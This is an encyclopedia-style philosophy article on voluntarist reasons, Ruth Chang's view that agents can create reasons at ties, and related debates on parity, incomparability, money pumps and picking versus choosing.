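# Voluntarist Reasons and the Tests of Rational Agency

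## What are voluntarist reasons, and what would make them essential to agency?

A voluntarist reason is a consideration that favours an action because the agent has willed it to be a reason. The term belongs to the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how agents decide, and ought to decide, what to do. On the usual view, agents find their reasons rather than create them. Thin ice, for example, is a reason to stay off the lake, whatever a skater wills. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2021) calls such reasons given reasons. She does not deny that people have them, but she thinks that agents can also create reasons, and that doing so is central to being a rational agent.

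In Chang's account, an agent can create a reason when she faces a tie, a choice in which her given reasons favour neither option over the other. (The options may be equal, incomparable, or what Chang calls on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.) *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) describes someone choosing between a career as a philosopher and one as a trapeze artist. She has looked into both from every angle, taken advice, and come to believe that her reasons have run out. She could simply pick, which means selecting one career without a reason to prefer it, as a shopper does with cans of soup. On Chang's view, she can also commit to some feature of one career as her reason for choosing it, and she then has more reason to choose that career.

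Swanepoel and Corks (2024) apply this idea to machines in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*. They argue that the ability to break a tie by creating a reason is a hallmark of agency, and that current AI systems lack it.

Whether agents can create reasons is a separate question from whether agency depends on creating them. Someone could agree that people create reasons and think this no more essential to their agency than composing songs. It is much harder to accept that rational agency requires creating reasons but nobody can create any, because there would then be no rational agents.

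### What favours an act and what moves the agent

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That would be her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to act. Other reasons only explain an act, without favouring it or being what motivates the agent. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, and her supposed infidelity motivates him, but no normative reason favours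 killing her, since she is faithful.

Normative reasons can compete. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What the joker ought to do depends on whether one reason outweighs the other. If neither does, she may tell the joke, but it is not true that she ought to. The same holds for either option at an ordinary tie. Voluntarist reasons, if there are any, change this by adding to what favours one option. This is a much stronger claim than that people can act when their reasons are tied. A whim can lead someone to take an option, and can explain why she took it, even if nothing new favours that option. So what agents do at ties, and what they later say about why, is direct evidence only about motivating and explanatory reasons.

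### Responding to reasons and being coherent

Philosophers draw a related distinction between substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to normative reasons, and structural rationality, which is coherence among one's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives examples of both kinds of failure. Someone who gambles her life savings on a horse race fails substantively, even if her attitudes are coherent. Someone fails structurally if she intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. This is a mistake whether or not the shopping is worth doing.

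An example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall shows why the difference matters. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If she does not intend to use one, she violates a requirement of coherence. According to Darwall, it does not follow that she has any reason to use one. He wanted to avoid what philosophers call bootstrapping, in which people acquire reasons merely by adopting an attitude, however vile.

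Voluntarism looks like bootstrapping, so Chang needs willing at a tie to supply something that coherence does not, and she says it does. A player who breaks the rules of a game she invented makes a mistake relative to the game, which she may have had no reason to play. But according to Chang, an agent who ignores a reason she has created fails to respond properly to her normative reasons. By that standard, someone who picks a career at a tie, plans around it and sticks to the plan has not yet shown more than structural rationality.

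Some philosophers oppose the distinction between structural and substantive rationality. John Broome uses the word "rationality" only for coherence, while Ralph Wedgwood argues that the two notions are the same. Benjamin Kiesewetter reduces structural rationality to substantive rationality, arguing that whenever an agent's attitudes are incoherent, the agent's reasons fail to support at least one of them. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) reply in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

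Critics of the reduction use a case that resembles a tie. Suppose a person's reasons permit a trip to the supermarket without requiring it, and she has to ride her bike to get there. Her reasons allow her to intend the trip, to believe that the ride is necessary, and to have no intention of riding, yet the combination is incoherent. Niko Kolodny and Errol Lord suggest that forming the intention to go changes her reasons about the ride. If so, a decision could alter reasons without the will being what makes them reasons. Chang's question still arises despite this dispute, since even philosophers who reserve "rationality" for coherence accept that an agent can have most reason to do something.

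### Three answers to what makes something a reason

Suppose a student's skill with numbers is a reason for her to become an accountant. Chang asks what makes it a reason. Her question is about grounding, the relation metaphysicians have in mind when they say that a substance is water in virtue of being H2O. People who agree that the student's skill is the reason can still disagree about what makes it one, which Chang calls the reason's source.

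Externalists, among them Plato and Derek Parfit, locate the source of a reason in a normative fact. A student's skill is a reason to become an accountant because accounting is a good career for people with that skill, or because it is simply a basic normative truth that the skill favours the career. Internalists, among them David Hume and Bernard Williams, locate the source in a desire. The student wants to spend her days working with numbers, and her skill is a reason because accounting would satisfy that desire. Voluntarists locate the source in an act of will. The student's skill is a reason to become an accountant because she wills it to be one.

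Most of the literature sets externalists against internalists, but Chang draws the more important distinction, between sources of reasons that an agent controls at will and sources that she does not. Desires belong with normative facts in the second group. In an example Chang adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, someone is offered a million dollars if she wants to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake. She can want to eat it for the money, and she can pay a hypnotist to produce the desire, but she cannot simply will herself to have it. So a reason whose source is a desire is a given reason, even though that source is inside the agent.

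Voluntarist reasons also differ from the reasons that promises create. A person who promises to meet a friend acquires a reason through an act of will, but Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, notes that on the standard account some principle or value explains why the promise has this effect. The principle or value is then the source of the reason, and the promise only makes it apply. No such principle or value explains a voluntarist reason, which is a large part of why many philosophers find the idea bizarre.

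The same fact can count as a reason twice, once because of a value or desire and once because a person wills it to be a reason. Chang imagines a person and her double who are both considering accounting and have the same skill and the same given reasons. One wills that her skill be a reason to become an accountant, and the other does not. The first then has more reason overall to become an accountant.

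Chang distinguishes the Passivist View, on which agents only recognise and respond to reasons, from the Activist View, on which they also create reasons. Her own version of the Activist View, hybrid voluntarism, keeps given reasons and lets created ones operate only where the given ones do not settle what to do.

### Why Kantians and existentialists do not count

Kantianism resembles voluntarism in deriving reasons from the will of a rational agent, but on Chang's reading a law, the Categorical Imperative, binds that will. Some Kantians trace the law to the intrinsic value of persons, while Christine Korsgaard argues that it is constitutive of action. Either way, the agent does not get to decide what to will and thereby which reasons to create. Existentialists let the agent choose freely but deny that her choice makes anything a reason. On the standard interpretation, which Chang follows,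 they hold that there are no normative reasons, only choices that people later present as reasoned.

She did not always exclude the Kantians. In 2009 she listed Kant and Korsgaard as voluntarists, and in 2013 she described Kant's account, as some interpreters read it, as the most developed defence of the view. In 2021 she granted that her newer reading is open to dispute, and mentioned neo-Kantians who let an agent's practical identity guide the agent's reasons. The condition behind the change matters more than the label. An agent creates a reason only if she controls which reason she creates, so a will that could arrive at only one result would not be creating reasons in this sense.

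### Grades of agency

The word "agent" covers both bacteria and judges, so a claim about what agency requires needs to specify the grade of agency involved. The least demanding grade is goal-directed behaviour. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances, so that ascribing goals to it helps to predict what it will do. Bacteria and chess programs meet this standard, but pocket calculators do not.

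The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* associates the standard conception with Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, typically with a goal and an idea of how to reach it. These are motivating reasons, and they can be bad ones. Dung describes a more demanding form, in which the agent has beliefs and can reflect on her reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He proposes that this is sufficient for intentional agency but leaves open whether it is necessary.

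Chang writes about the grade of agency called rational agency, which involves normative reasons. The agent recognises what favours an act and responds to it. Othello acts intentionally when he kills Desdemona, but he does not respond to any normative reason in doing so.

Autonomous or responsible agency is harder to define. Harry Frankfurt held that persons, unlike other agents, have desires about their own desires, so they can identify with some motives and not others. Michael Bratman holds that an agent governs herself through policies about which desires to treat as justifying reasons when she deliberates. Swanepoel and Corks add that human agents are accountable for what they do. Dung uses "autonomy" in a much weaker sense, to mean the ability to start behaving without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. A cat is highly autonomous in this sense, even though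 we don't hold cats accountable for what they do.

An older debate shows why the grades of agency should be kept distinct. David Velleman objected that the standard theory, which explains actions by the mental states that cause them, leaves out the agent's own participation and so misses human action at its best. Alfred Mele replied that a theory of intentional action does not fail just because it leaves the finest kinds of human agency undescribed. Similarly, even if creating reasons marks the fullest form of human agency, it does not follow that a being that never creates one is not an agent. Swanepoel and Corks are open to this objection because they start from intentional and autonomous action, argue by way of rational decision-making, and draw a conclusion about "agency" without saying which grade they mean.

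### Four claims, and the difference between a power and its use

Even with the grade fixed, there are several ways in which creating reasons might matter to agency:

- It might be constitutive, meaning that it is part of what it is to be an agent of that grade, so that nothing lacking it is one. One clear counterexample refutes this.
- It might be a hallmark, a typical sign. Exceptions are then harmless, as penguins are to the claim that birds typically fly.
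- It might be a valuable exercise of agency, something that makes a life more the agent's own. Nothing follows about who or what counts as an agent.
- It might be evidence of agency, more common among agents than among other things. Being typical is not enough for this: agents typically use energy, and so do refrigerators.

Chang uses the words "central" and "crucially", which fit the constitutive claim but don't quite state it. In 2013 she also noted that philosophers sometimes use "willing" for an activity constitutive of agency itself. This broad use makes it easy to move from the plausible claim that every agent wills things to the much less obvious claim that every agent wills considerations into being reasons.

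Swanepoel and Corks describe the ability to create reasons as a hallmark, as a criterion, and as "partially constitutive of agential decision-making". Only the constitutive claim would justify concluding that a system is not an agent just because it cannot create reasons. Their stated conclusion is only that AI lacks this one feature.

Their constitutive claim also has to concern a capacity. If it concerned use, every decision would involve creating a reason, yet they say that an agent's reasons almost always favour one option. Chang writes both of a power to create reasons and of exercising it, and an agent can have the power without exercising it. A person might never meet a tie, or might meet many and pick every time, and still have the power, much as a sleeper keeps the capacity to act. A single created reason would therefore establish the capacity, whereas a record of picking is little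 evidence that an agent lacks it, though a long run of momentous ties all settled by coin toss would begin to count against it.

When an agent's given reasons favour neither of two options, can she make a consideration a normative reason by willing it to be one? If she can, is this capacity constitutive of rational agency, so that a being that recognises and responds to every given reason it has, but lacks this capacity, is not a rational agent?

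## When does means-ends reasoning fail to settle a choice?

Means-ends reasoning works out what an agent should do from what she is trying to achieve. Its basic rule, the instrumental principle, says that an agent who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it must either intend the means or give up the end. A shopper breaks this rule if she intends to buy groceries and believes she has to bike to the store, but will not get on her bike. Often, though, several means would work, and the principle then requires the agent to take one of them but does not settle which.

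People have many ends, and their options serve those ends to different degrees. Decision theorists therefore add the assumption that an agent can rank her options by how well they serve her ends overall. She should then choose an option that no other beats. The economist Amartya Sen calls this rule maximising and contrasts it with optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other.

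If the agent can compare every pair of options, maximising and optimising permit the same choices. They differ when neither of two options is better and the two are not equal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, maximising then permits both options, while optimising permits neither. So means-ends reasoning can leave a choice open either because several options share the top value or because the ranking does not cover every pair of options.

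### Buridan's ass and the shared top value

The standard example of two options tied for best is a hungry donkey standing midway between two identical piles of hay. The donkey has no reason to go to one pile rather than the other, and if it waits for a reason it will starve. The example is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, although it does not appear in his surviving works. He thought that the will follows the intellect's judgement about which option is better, but can delay acting while the intellect investigates further. Critics probably invented the donkey to mock this view.

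The puzzle is much older than Buridan. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle mentions a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty, stands equally far from food and drink, and so stays where he is. Aristotle was ridiculing the idea that the Earth keeps still because it has no more reason to move one way than another. In the late eleventh century the theologian al-Ghazali imagined a man who may take only one of two equally attractive dates. Al-Ghazali thought the man would obviously take one, so the will must be able to distinguish between things that are exactly alike. Spinoza accepted that a person in perfect balance would die of hunger and thirst, while Leibniz denied that perfect balance ever occurs.

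Al-Ghazali holds that the will can select, which is less than Chang claims for it. The man in al-Ghazali's example picks one of two dates to eat, but he has no more reason to pick that one than the other.

Saving time gives the donkey a reason to eat from one of the piles rather than keep hesitating, but no reason to prefer the left pile to the right. Suppose each pile is worth 10 and loses 1 in value for each minute the donkey hesitates. After three minutes, either pile is worth 7, so the difference between them is still zero. (If the left pile were closer, saving time would favour it, but then the options would not have been tied once time was taken into account.) The donkey could simply pick the left pile, but saving time would not be its reason for picking that pile over the right one.

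Exact equality is rare in choices that people find hard. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, challenges readers to think of two options that are better in different respects but exactly equally good overall. He thinks equality nearly always involves options that are alike in quality, such as two cans of the same brand of beans.

### Sartre's student and the gap

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his mother lived only for him and would despair if he left. Staying was sure to help her, whereas if he left he might be held in a Spanish camp on the way or end up with a desk job.

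Means-ends reasoning supports staying if the student's end is to help his mother, and going if his end is to fight for France. It doesn't determine how much one end counts against the other. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls a dilemma like this non-symmetrical, because different values favour the two options. In a symmetrical dilemma, equally strong obligations of the same kind conflict. The novel *Sophie's Choice* gives a symmetrical example, in which a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Her options may be equally bad, in which case her choice is structured like the donkey's rather than the student's.

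Sartre's case of the student is an example of a gap only if the student has good reasons both to stay and to go. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, follows the existentialist reading, on which Sartre denied that the student has such reasons.

But if the student does have them, why think there is a gap rather than two equally good options? Suppose someone offers him a slightly safer route to England, which makes going a bit better than it was. If going and staying had been exactly equal, he ought now to go. It is hard to believe that the safer route settles the matter, which suggests that the options were not exactly equal.

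### The small improvement test

Joseph Raz applies the small improvement test to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that an improved A is better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equal, the improved A would also be better than B. It isn't, so A and B are not equal.

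Means-ends reasoning can fail to settle a choice when two options score equally. Suppose an agent scores options A and B on two equally weighted criteria, and A gets (8, 4) while B gets (4, 8). Both average 6. Raising A's first score by half a point brings its average to 6.25, so A now beats B. Because this small improvement breaks the tie, the original options were equal.

Now suppose that any weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for the first criterion, and that the second gets 1 − *w*. Then A is worth 4 + 4*w*, B is worth 8 − 4*w*, and the improved A is worth 4 + 4.5*w*.

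| Weight on first criterion | A (8, 4) | B (4, 8) | Improved A (8.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

A scores higher than B under some permissible weights and lower under others. The improved A scores higher than the original under every weight, but it scores higher than B only if the first weight is above about 0.47. If one option is better than another only when it scores higher under every permissible weight, then neither version of A is better than B, and B is not better than either of them. But if A's first score rises above 10, A scores higher than B under every permissible weight.

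*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that decision theorists often represent incomplete preferences this way, with a set of utility functions rather than one. The same structure appears in machines that optimise several objectives at once. The example shows that a gap is coherent, but not why a range of weights should be permissible, and philosophers disagree about that.

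### Ignorance or vagueness?

Epistemicists attribute the apparent gap to ignorance. They think that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and that in the example there is a correct weight that nobody knows. Their best argument is that people find it very hard to compare things that are good in very different ways, so someone who judges that neither career is better may only be entitled to judge that she isn't sure.

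Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with choices where the agent is the authority. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is difficult to say what she could be ignorant of. (Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the taste of the coffee might fade from memory before the tea is finished, so she offers a second example with two dresses hanging side by side.)

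People don't have this authority over which career is better, so Chang gives a more abstract argument for those cases. She assumes that one dollar of salary can't turn a legal career from worse than a philosophical career into better than it. The legal career is better with enough dollars added and worse with enough taken away, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If the careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then make the difference, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equal. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair of careers. But a determined epistemicist can reject the assumption and say that some dollar does make the difference, though nobody can tell which.

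John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, counting his hairs won't settle whether he is bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. An advantage of this view is that it explains hard choices with something everyone already accepts. Nicolas Espinoza argued in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability, and Chang agrees that the test, taken alone, is consistent with vagueness.

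Broome also argues that vagueness rules out any other explanation. He considers a series of legal careers, ranging from clearly better than the clarinet career to clearly worse. If the middle of the series contained a zone where it is false that either career is better, that zone would presumably have a vague upper edge. For a legal career on that edge, it would be false that the clarinet career is better, but not false that the legal career is better. According to Broome's "collapsing principle", the legal career would then be better, so it could not be on a vague edge. Broome concludes that there is vagueness but no such zone.

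The collapsing principle is the weak point of the collapsing argument, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to it. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), doubts the argument and builds a model in which vagueness and gaps coexist. Henrik Andersson, in *How It All Relates*, agrees with Broome that one of the three standard relations always holds, but thinks the argument fails to establish this.

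Chang objects that people can resolve ordinary vagueness by stipulation. If Herbert is borderline bald, they can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald, but deciding to call Mozart more creative than Michelangelo leaves open how the two compare. I find it hard to put much weight on this because of an example of Elson's. Someone has to choose the shortest tall man in a crowded room, and each extra millimetre costs a pound. She would probably think about it for a while, even though the only difficulty is that "tall" is vague. So vagueness can also make a question seem open.

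### Incomparability, parity or several permissible rankings?

Raz accepts that there are gaps and concludes that the options are incomparable. This follows if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways options can compare and none of them applies. He also argues that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. A person who is offered money to leave her spouse for a month will typically be indignant. Raz thinks this is because seeing companionship and money as incomparable is part of being capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since people who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability relative to the social conventions people take part in.

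Chang thinks there is a fourth way to compare things, parity, and her main argument for it is the chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small improvement test, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Suppose also that there is a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad one, and that each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then claims that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If we apply this claim at each step from Talentlessi back to Michelangelo, it follows that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. None of the three standard relations holds between them, so there must be a fourth.

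In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that when two things are on a par, the difference between them has a size but no direction. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, differ in tastiness, but the difference doesn't favour either dessert.

Chang admits that the principle about small changes has exceptions. Some economists thought that one person's welfare can't be balanced against another's, and compared states of society only by the Pareto rule, which counts a state as better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The rule makes the welfare levels (10, 9) and (9, 10) incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second pair to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change has made the states comparable. Chang therefore restricts her principle to cases where the agent can trade one consideration off against another. The restriction matters for A and B in the numerical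 example. Under the Pareto rule, no increase in A's first score would make it better than B, whereas with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, any first score above 10 is enough.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument is either question-begging or a sorites, like removing one grain of sand at a time to prove that a single grain is a heap. Andersson raises the question-begging worry in *Parity and Comparability*. Chang replies that sound arguments can have the same form (zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another). This is true, but it shows only that the chaining argument could be sound. Someone who already thinks that "comparable" has a blurry boundary has little reason to accept the principle at every step.

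Philosophers have also tried to model parity mathematically. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents values as lists of numbers, one for each dimension, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par. Representing each option by a single interval works less well. Option A's interval would run from 5.6 to 6.4 and an improved A's from 5.8 to 6.7, and the overlap hides the fact that the improved A is better under every weighting. Chang goes further in *Parity, interval value, and choice* and argues that intervals are incompatible with parity.

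Rabinowicz explains parity without a new kind of preference. He holds that one option is better than another if rationality requires preferring it, and that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. In the numerical example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one permissible ordering. An agent must prefer the improved A to the original, but may rank B above or below both. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz develop this into a theory of degrees, on which an option comes closer to being better as more of the permissible orderings favour it. If all the weights in the range count equally, A ranks above B in 50% of the orderings and the improved A in about 65%. I think the best thing about the view is that a small improvement can matter without being decisive. Johan Gustafsson objects that if Chang's argument establishes a fourth value relation, a parallel argument should establish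 a fourth kind of preference, which Rabinowicz wanted to avoid.

### Which explanations leave room for a created reason?

Chang's created reasons operate only where given reasons don't settle the choice. If epistemicism is true, given reasons nearly always do settle it. Sartre's student might commit himself to going to England when he had more reason to stay, and his commitment would not change that. Created reasons could operate only when the options were exactly equal, and Chang thinks picking is the appropriate response in those cases anyway.

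If "better than" is vague, it is indeterminate whether there is room for voluntarist reasons. Elson thinks that an agent may then take either option, and that this has few implications for what agency is. He accepts that she could change her reasons by changing her desires, for example by seeing a therapist who strengthens her desire for one option. But a reason produced this way would still be a given reason.

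When options are incomparable, the given reasons favour neither, so the will could settle the choice. Raz thinks the will does this without creating reasons, whereas Chang thinks the will can create them. But Chang doubts that rational agents can do so when options are incomparable, because she thinks choosing between such options lies outside rational agency. Parity suits her view much better, because the agent has compared the options and reached a conclusion that favours neither.

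The permissible-orderings view also leaves room for voluntarist reasons, but it offers a more modest account of what commitment does. An agent who commits to A may just be adopting one of the rankings open to her. She now prefers A, but she has no more reason to choose it than before. The small improvement test can't show which account is right, because it only concerns how the options compare before she commits.

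### The money pump

The completeness axiom of orthodox decision theory requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) cites a common defence of the axiom, that people do choose in the end, and several theorists who reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. The defence is weak because Sartre's student will end up either in England or at home, and neither outcome would show that he had ranked the two.

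Money-pump arguments are a more serious challenge. They try to show that an agent who violates some requirement could end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face. Gustafsson defends every axiom of expected utility theory this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose an agent has the improved A, and someone offers to trade her B for it. Neither is better, so she may accept. Someone then offers her the original A for B, and again she may accept. She has now swapped the improved A for the original, which is worse under every permissible weight. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would not do this, because if she were willing to give up the improved A for B, she would prefer B to the original A.

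The gap makes this loss possible but not inevitable, because the agent could have refused either trade. Cyclic preferences are worse in this respect, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a positive reason to make each trade and will pay to get back to where she started.

An agent with gaps in her preferences can also protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She would then keep B after giving up the improved A. I don't think this policy gives her complete preferences in all but name. If she had started with B and had never been offered the improved A, the policy would let her swap B for the original A, whereas someone who simply preferred B would refuse in both cases. The money pump works only if the agent ignores what she has given up. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses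 that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, and calls a crucial one in the case against incompleteness likely false.

Broome replies instead that an agent may reverse an earlier choice as long as she repudiates it, and that endorsing both choices at the same time would be puzzling. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that some options, such as careers, are only worth choosing if one sticks with them, which counts against constant switching. Chang replies that an agent who commits to B creates a reason to stay with it. This would stop the pump, but so would the policy about past options, without any created reasons. The money pump therefore gives little support to voluntarism.

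Gaps cause a separate problem when there is risk. In a case from Caspar Hare, an agent chooses between two gambles on a coin toss. Gamble X gives her an improved A on heads and an improved B on tails, while gamble Y gives her the original B on heads and the original A on tails. However the coin lands, X's prize is not better than Y's. Yet X offers the same even chance of an A or a B, with both improved. Hare thinks she should choose X, and the range of weights supports this choice. If each improvement adds half a point to the option's stronger criterion, X's expected value is 0.25 higher under every weight. Philosophers still disagree about whether she has a reason to choose X.

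*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from cases with risk. It relies on Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Negative Dominance, a principle about what is good for individuals, and some weak assumptions together rule out various kinds of incomplete value. The paper leaves open which principle to give up.

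Suppose some argument of this kind succeeds, so rational agents must have complete preferences. The agent in the numerical example could comply by settling on a weight of 0.45, which ranks B above both versions of A, or 0.55, which ranks both versions of A above B. Both weights would protect her from the money pump equally well. Like the donkey's reason to save time, her reason to avoid exploitation favors settling on some weight, but not either of these over the other.

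## Can an agent get past a tie without a new reason?

People often get past ties. A shopper who wants soup, for example, takes one can from a row of identical cans. In "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this picking, and contrast it with choosing, in which the agent decides for reasons.

### Picking

In their account, an agent has to pick when she can't take both options, is indifferent between them, and would rather have either than neither. Like Buridan's donkey, the shopper has a reason to take one of the options but no reason to prefer the left one. She still acts intentionally and for a reason, because taking the left can is a way of getting soup.

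A sceptic could reply that picking never happens, because some unnoticed preference always decides the choice. Perhaps the shopper tends to reach for whatever is nearest her right hand. That may well explain which can she takes, but she doesn't think a can is better for being on the right. If a clerk had swapped the two cans beforehand, she would have been just as happy with the other one. The sceptic has to show that she prefers one can, not just that something caused her to reach for it.

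Tossing a coin doesn't let her avoid picking either. She would have to assign heads to one can and tails to the other, and she has no reason to prefer one assignment. If she tosses another coin to settle that, the same problem comes up again. A rule such as "always take the left one" only helps if someone has already picked it over "always take the right one". So an agent at a perfect tie sometimes has no option but to pick.

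Ullmann-Margalit thinks picking is pervasive, especially in commercialised societies, which would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose every time. She also suggests that picking may underlie what people are. This could mean that a person's reasons rest on further reasons until they reach her most basic ends, which she can't have chosen for any deeper reason. But she picked those ends only if she selected them at all, and she may simply have grown up with them.

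### Brain recordings of picking and choosing

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary decisions in the same people. The researchers recruited 20 participants and analysed data from 18. Each participant first rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. They then saw pairs of these organisations and pressed a left or right key. In deliberate trials, they chose which organisation could receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both could receive $500 whichever key they pressed. A lottery determined which donations the researchers made. Each participant completed 360 trials, half of each kind.

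Participants took 2.33 seconds on average to make a deliberate decision and 0.99 seconds to make an arbitrary one. Their deliberate choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time, compared with 52% for their arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

The researchers were looking for the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp detect before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet had found that it starts before people report having decided to move, and some took his result to show that conscious decisions don't cause actions. But his participants made movements that served no purpose. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary decisions, but no significant one before deliberate decisions. They suggest that in arbitrary decisions, random fluctuations in neural activity build up to a threshold and trigger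 the movement, whereas deliberate decisions depend mainly on how the person values the options.

The evidence that the signal is absent before deliberate decisions is weaker than the evidence that it is smaller. Reviewers of Maoz and colleagues' first submission raised this point, and also worried that a filter had removed slow signals. The researchers repeated the analysis with a gentler filter and still found a difference between the two kinds of decision. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. By convention, a value below about 0.33 is substantial evidence of no effect. The original values for deliberate decisions were 0.47 and 0.97, which are inconclusive. Measuring the signal against a different baseline lowered the value to 0.332, right at the cutoff.

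Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), Pech, Caspar and colleagues had 50 people squeeze handgrips to collect virtual paint, which earned them money in some conditions and nothing in another. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices, the opposite of the 2019 result. Maoz was an author of both studies. Pech and colleagues list three other experiments that found no significant difference, including one that compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump. None of these studies repeated the charity task, so differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. It is also unclear what the signal measures. *Probing for intentions* found that its early build-up was unrelated to whether people reported being aware of preparing to move.

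The charity experiment would tell us little about created reasons even if every laboratory could reproduce its result. In the deliberate trials, people mostly followed preferences they had already reported, and even in the pairs that the researchers classed as hard, the two options differed by one rating point. The experiment therefore compares picking with responding to given reasons, and participants never had to commit to an option at a tie.

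In *Hard Choices*, Chang mentions other brain research as a possible neurological basis for her view, because it found differences between choices that follow external reasons and choices that follow an internal state. But desires are internal states too, and the reasons they provide are given reasons in her sense. Brain recordings can help explain how someone came to press a key, but they can't show that she had more reason to press it.

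### Why not toss a coin for a career?

Tossing a coin seems a fine way to choose between cans of soup, but hardly anyone would use it to choose a career, or to decide whether to stay with a parent or go to war. Chang explains that the soup cans are equally good, whereas the careers are on a par. She says it would be intrinsically irrational to choose between the careers by flipping a coin. She reserves the word "picking" for options that are equally good, and calls an arbitrary selection between incomparable options "plumping".

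Elson offers a simpler explanation, that thinking has benefits but takes time and effort. Suppose there is a 1% chance that another minute of thought would reveal that one of two cans is better by ten cents. The minute is then worth a tenth of a cent. A 1% chance of discovering that one career is better by the equivalent of $50,000 is worth $500, which would justify quite a lot of thinking. House hunters keep deliberating after concluding that neither of two houses is better, and on Elson's view this makes sense because they could be wrong and a mistake would be expensive.

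His best example is a choice between two bunches of bananas, one slightly riper and the other bigger. Neither is better and they are not exactly equal, yet it would be silly to get out a notebook and a food scale to decide. The example is awkward for Chang's explanation because she allows that options can be on a par even in minor choices, such as which toaster oven to buy. If parity made coin tosses irrational, it should be irrational to toss a coin for the bananas.

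Chang could reply that Elson's explanation no longer works when people are practically certain that neither option is better. Practical certainty, in her sense, depends on the stakes. Someone on her way to work may be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights to keep going without checking, but she would need to be much surer that she hadn't left a baby in a hot car. Chang thinks it is irrational to act as though something might be false when one is practically certain of it.

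Elson responds with the example of a prisoner who has to wait an hour for his chance to escape. The prisoner is certain that hitting the guard with a flowerpot would be better than locking him in a bathroom, but he can sensibly keep thinking, to reassure himself and to plan for contingencies. The example shows that certainty doesn't make all further thought pointless. But the prisoner has already decided, unlike someone who is sure that neither career is better and still has to choose.

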